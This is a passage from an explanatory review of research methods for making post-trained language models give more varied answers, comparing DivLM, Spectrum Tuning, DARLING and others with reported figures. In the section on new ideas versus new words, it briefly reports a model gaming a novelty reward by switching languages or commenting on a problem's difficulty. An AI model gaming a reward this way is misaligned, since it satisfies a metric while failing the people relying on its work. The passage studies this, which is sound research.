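Solati Dehkordi and Lampos describe a related 2025 method by Anschel and colleagues that rewards a model for varying the option it selects, rather than for producing texts that are far apart. This method suits a request like "Name a tree", where the options are easy to count, better than a request for a story.

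### Genre, tone and part of an assistant

Two stories can differ in several ways at once, and a single yes-or-no judgement of whether they differ doesn't show which. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos propose DivLM, which rewards variety in genre, tone, style and names separately. In a group of ten stories with three possible tones, the most even split is 3, 3 and 4. If eight stories are sombre, one is humorous and one is neutral, each sombre story gets 0.33 for tone and the other two get 0.67. Three quality checks test whether a story follows the prompt, reaches an ending and leaves out remarks about the task. A story receives its variety reward only if it passes at least two of them.

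Before this stage, DivLM also combines a base model with its assistant. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained the base model further on 18 million tokens of fiction, which made it more varied but poor at following instructions. They then added back part of what post-training had changed:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{fiction}}+s\,(\theta_{\text{assistant}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Each θ stands for all of a model's internal numbers, and s is the share of post-training to restore. With s at 0.4 or below, the model couldn't maintain the required quality during reinforcement learning. At 1, it was reliable but had little room to become more varied, so they chose 0.6.

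The average embedding distance between stories rose from 42% to 76% of the distance between human stories for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 42% to 60% for Gemma 2 9B. Quality also improved, mainly because more stories reached an ending. Human readers gave DivLM's sets of stories 3.9 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 3.0 for the weighted method. They didn't rate stories from the original Llama or from humans, so the comparison with those relies on automatic measures.

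The study also tested a competing method from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). This method scores quality and variety jointly using a determinantal point process, a mathematical tool that favours sets of replies whose embeddings point in different directions. On the story data, it kept quality high but increased the average distance only from 0.125 to 0.135.

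Earlier systems combined base and assistant models within a single text by running several models at once, which takes more computation for every reply. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) instead teaches one model to insert a marker that opens a passage of freer, base-like writing. Human annotators rated its output more creative than the ordinary assistant's in 70.3% of cases, and its output was at least as diverse as that of the systems with several models.

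### Learning a whole distribution

All the methods so far push a model away from its usual answers without setting a target for how common each answer should be. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) provide that target through training data. They show a base model a description of a task, followed by many outputs from the same source in random order. The source could be one person's survey answers, a set of poems in a given form or draws from a random number generator. The model learns to predict only the outputs.

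When it predicts the first output, the model has nothing to go on but the description, so its best strategy is to match how often each answer occurs. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement. If the model gives "agree" a probability of p, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln p-0.4\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67. At p = 0.98, the value that preference training could produce from the same 60–40 split, it is 1.58. The minority's answers are rare enough that a model can ignore them and still please most people, but ignoring them raises the loss when the aim is to predict everyone's answers.

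Sorensen's team assembled more than 90 tasks and trained models from three families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows averages over the three families. The last two rows show the distance from people's real answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

| | Base model | Assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different valid answers in 100, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Different valid answers in 100, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
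| Distance on international opinion surveys | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Distance on contested political questions | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The training didn't use any of the data behind the last two rows, so they are a real test on opinions, which few of these methods have had. The models trained with Spectrum Tuning came much closer than the assistants to the real split of opinion. But the base models were nearly as close, so Spectrum Tuning mostly preserves what ordinary post-training would have lost. On the political questions, the trained models predicted people's written opinions no better than the base models did. These tests also measure only how well a model matches existing opinions, not whether it can write a statement that starts a new dispute.

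Models trained with Spectrum Tuning did worse than ordinary assistants on general tasks and often missed instructions such as a word limit. On one set of open-ended chat prompts, they gave significantly more answers that were both usable and different from one another than either the base model or the assistant did, but on another set they were about level with the base model. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving good single answers may conflict so much with covering the range of possible answers that developers will need a separate model for each.

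### Better replies to choose between

Changing the training data can help without a new objective. Raters can choose only between the replies they see, so the Community Alignment dataset collects people's preferences between deliberately varied replies. Song notes that verbalized sampling can serve the same purpose during training.

Many measures of variety give short texts higher scores, so selecting training data for variety can accidentally favor short replies. *Diverse, not Short* therefore keeps the preferred and rejected replies in each training pair similar in length. Training on only 3,000 pairs made Llama 3.1 8B and two Olmo 2 models more varied on four creative tasks, with at most a slight drop in quality. The smaller Olmo model could also supply varied examples for larger ones, so a developer may not need a powerful model to make the data.

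### New ideas or new words?

Models tend to become varied in whatever way the reward measures. When Li's team replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that no other reply contained, the 8B model gave 3.6 different answers in ten replies, compared with 5.5 under the classifier. In mathematics, the model learned to increase this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

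Embedding distance has a similar weakness. One version of DivLM replaced the rewards for genre, tone, style and names with one for embedding distance. Its stories ended up as far apart as the full method's, but they covered hardly any more tones or styles than the original Llama's.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* looked at two features that these rewards don't target, a story's emotional arc and its type of opening. Both still became more uniform under training methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference data contain hidden signals favouring certain patterns, which training amplifies. A model could therefore learn to vary the genre and tone of its stories while still giving them similar openings and emotional arcs.

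Some of the added variety is in the stories' ideas as well as their wording. The judges in Chung's study read summaries, which remove most differences in wording, and still found the new model's stories more varied than GPT-4o's. For a prompt in which someone asks a trembling new king why he is shaking, GPT-4o's four stories were all about self-doubt in a new position of power. The new model's stories included one about a bear prince facing an arranged marriage and one about a child who meets spirits while diving. Another, about a couple sheltering from a storm, had little to do with the prompt, which shows that a model can also look varied by drifting off the subject.

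### From small models to large assistants

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger assistants have more variety to regain, according to *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), which tested models on stories beginning "Once upon a time". The stories from instruction-tuned models generally became less varied as the models got bigger. This was also true when the prompt asked for several different stories at once, except that the variety of Llama's stories stayed about the same.

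DARLING provides the best evidence on scale. It barely raised the 8B model's variety above its original level, but it raised the 70B model's by 44%, to well above the 2.9 different answers that GPT-4o gave on the same benchmark. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one 2024 model, and current frontier models go through far more reinforcement learning. These studies also measure variety only within a single model. If several companies trained with the same classifier and reward model, each assistant might give a wider range of answers, but that range might still be much the same from one assistant to another.

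It is unclear whether any company has used one of these methods in a released assistant. Researchers at Meta developed both DivPO and DARLING, and Midjourney supported the work on weighted pairs, so both companies know about at least some of the methods. DeepSeek's V3.2, a commercial model, is far more varied than its predecessor, but there is no evidence that any of these methods made it so.
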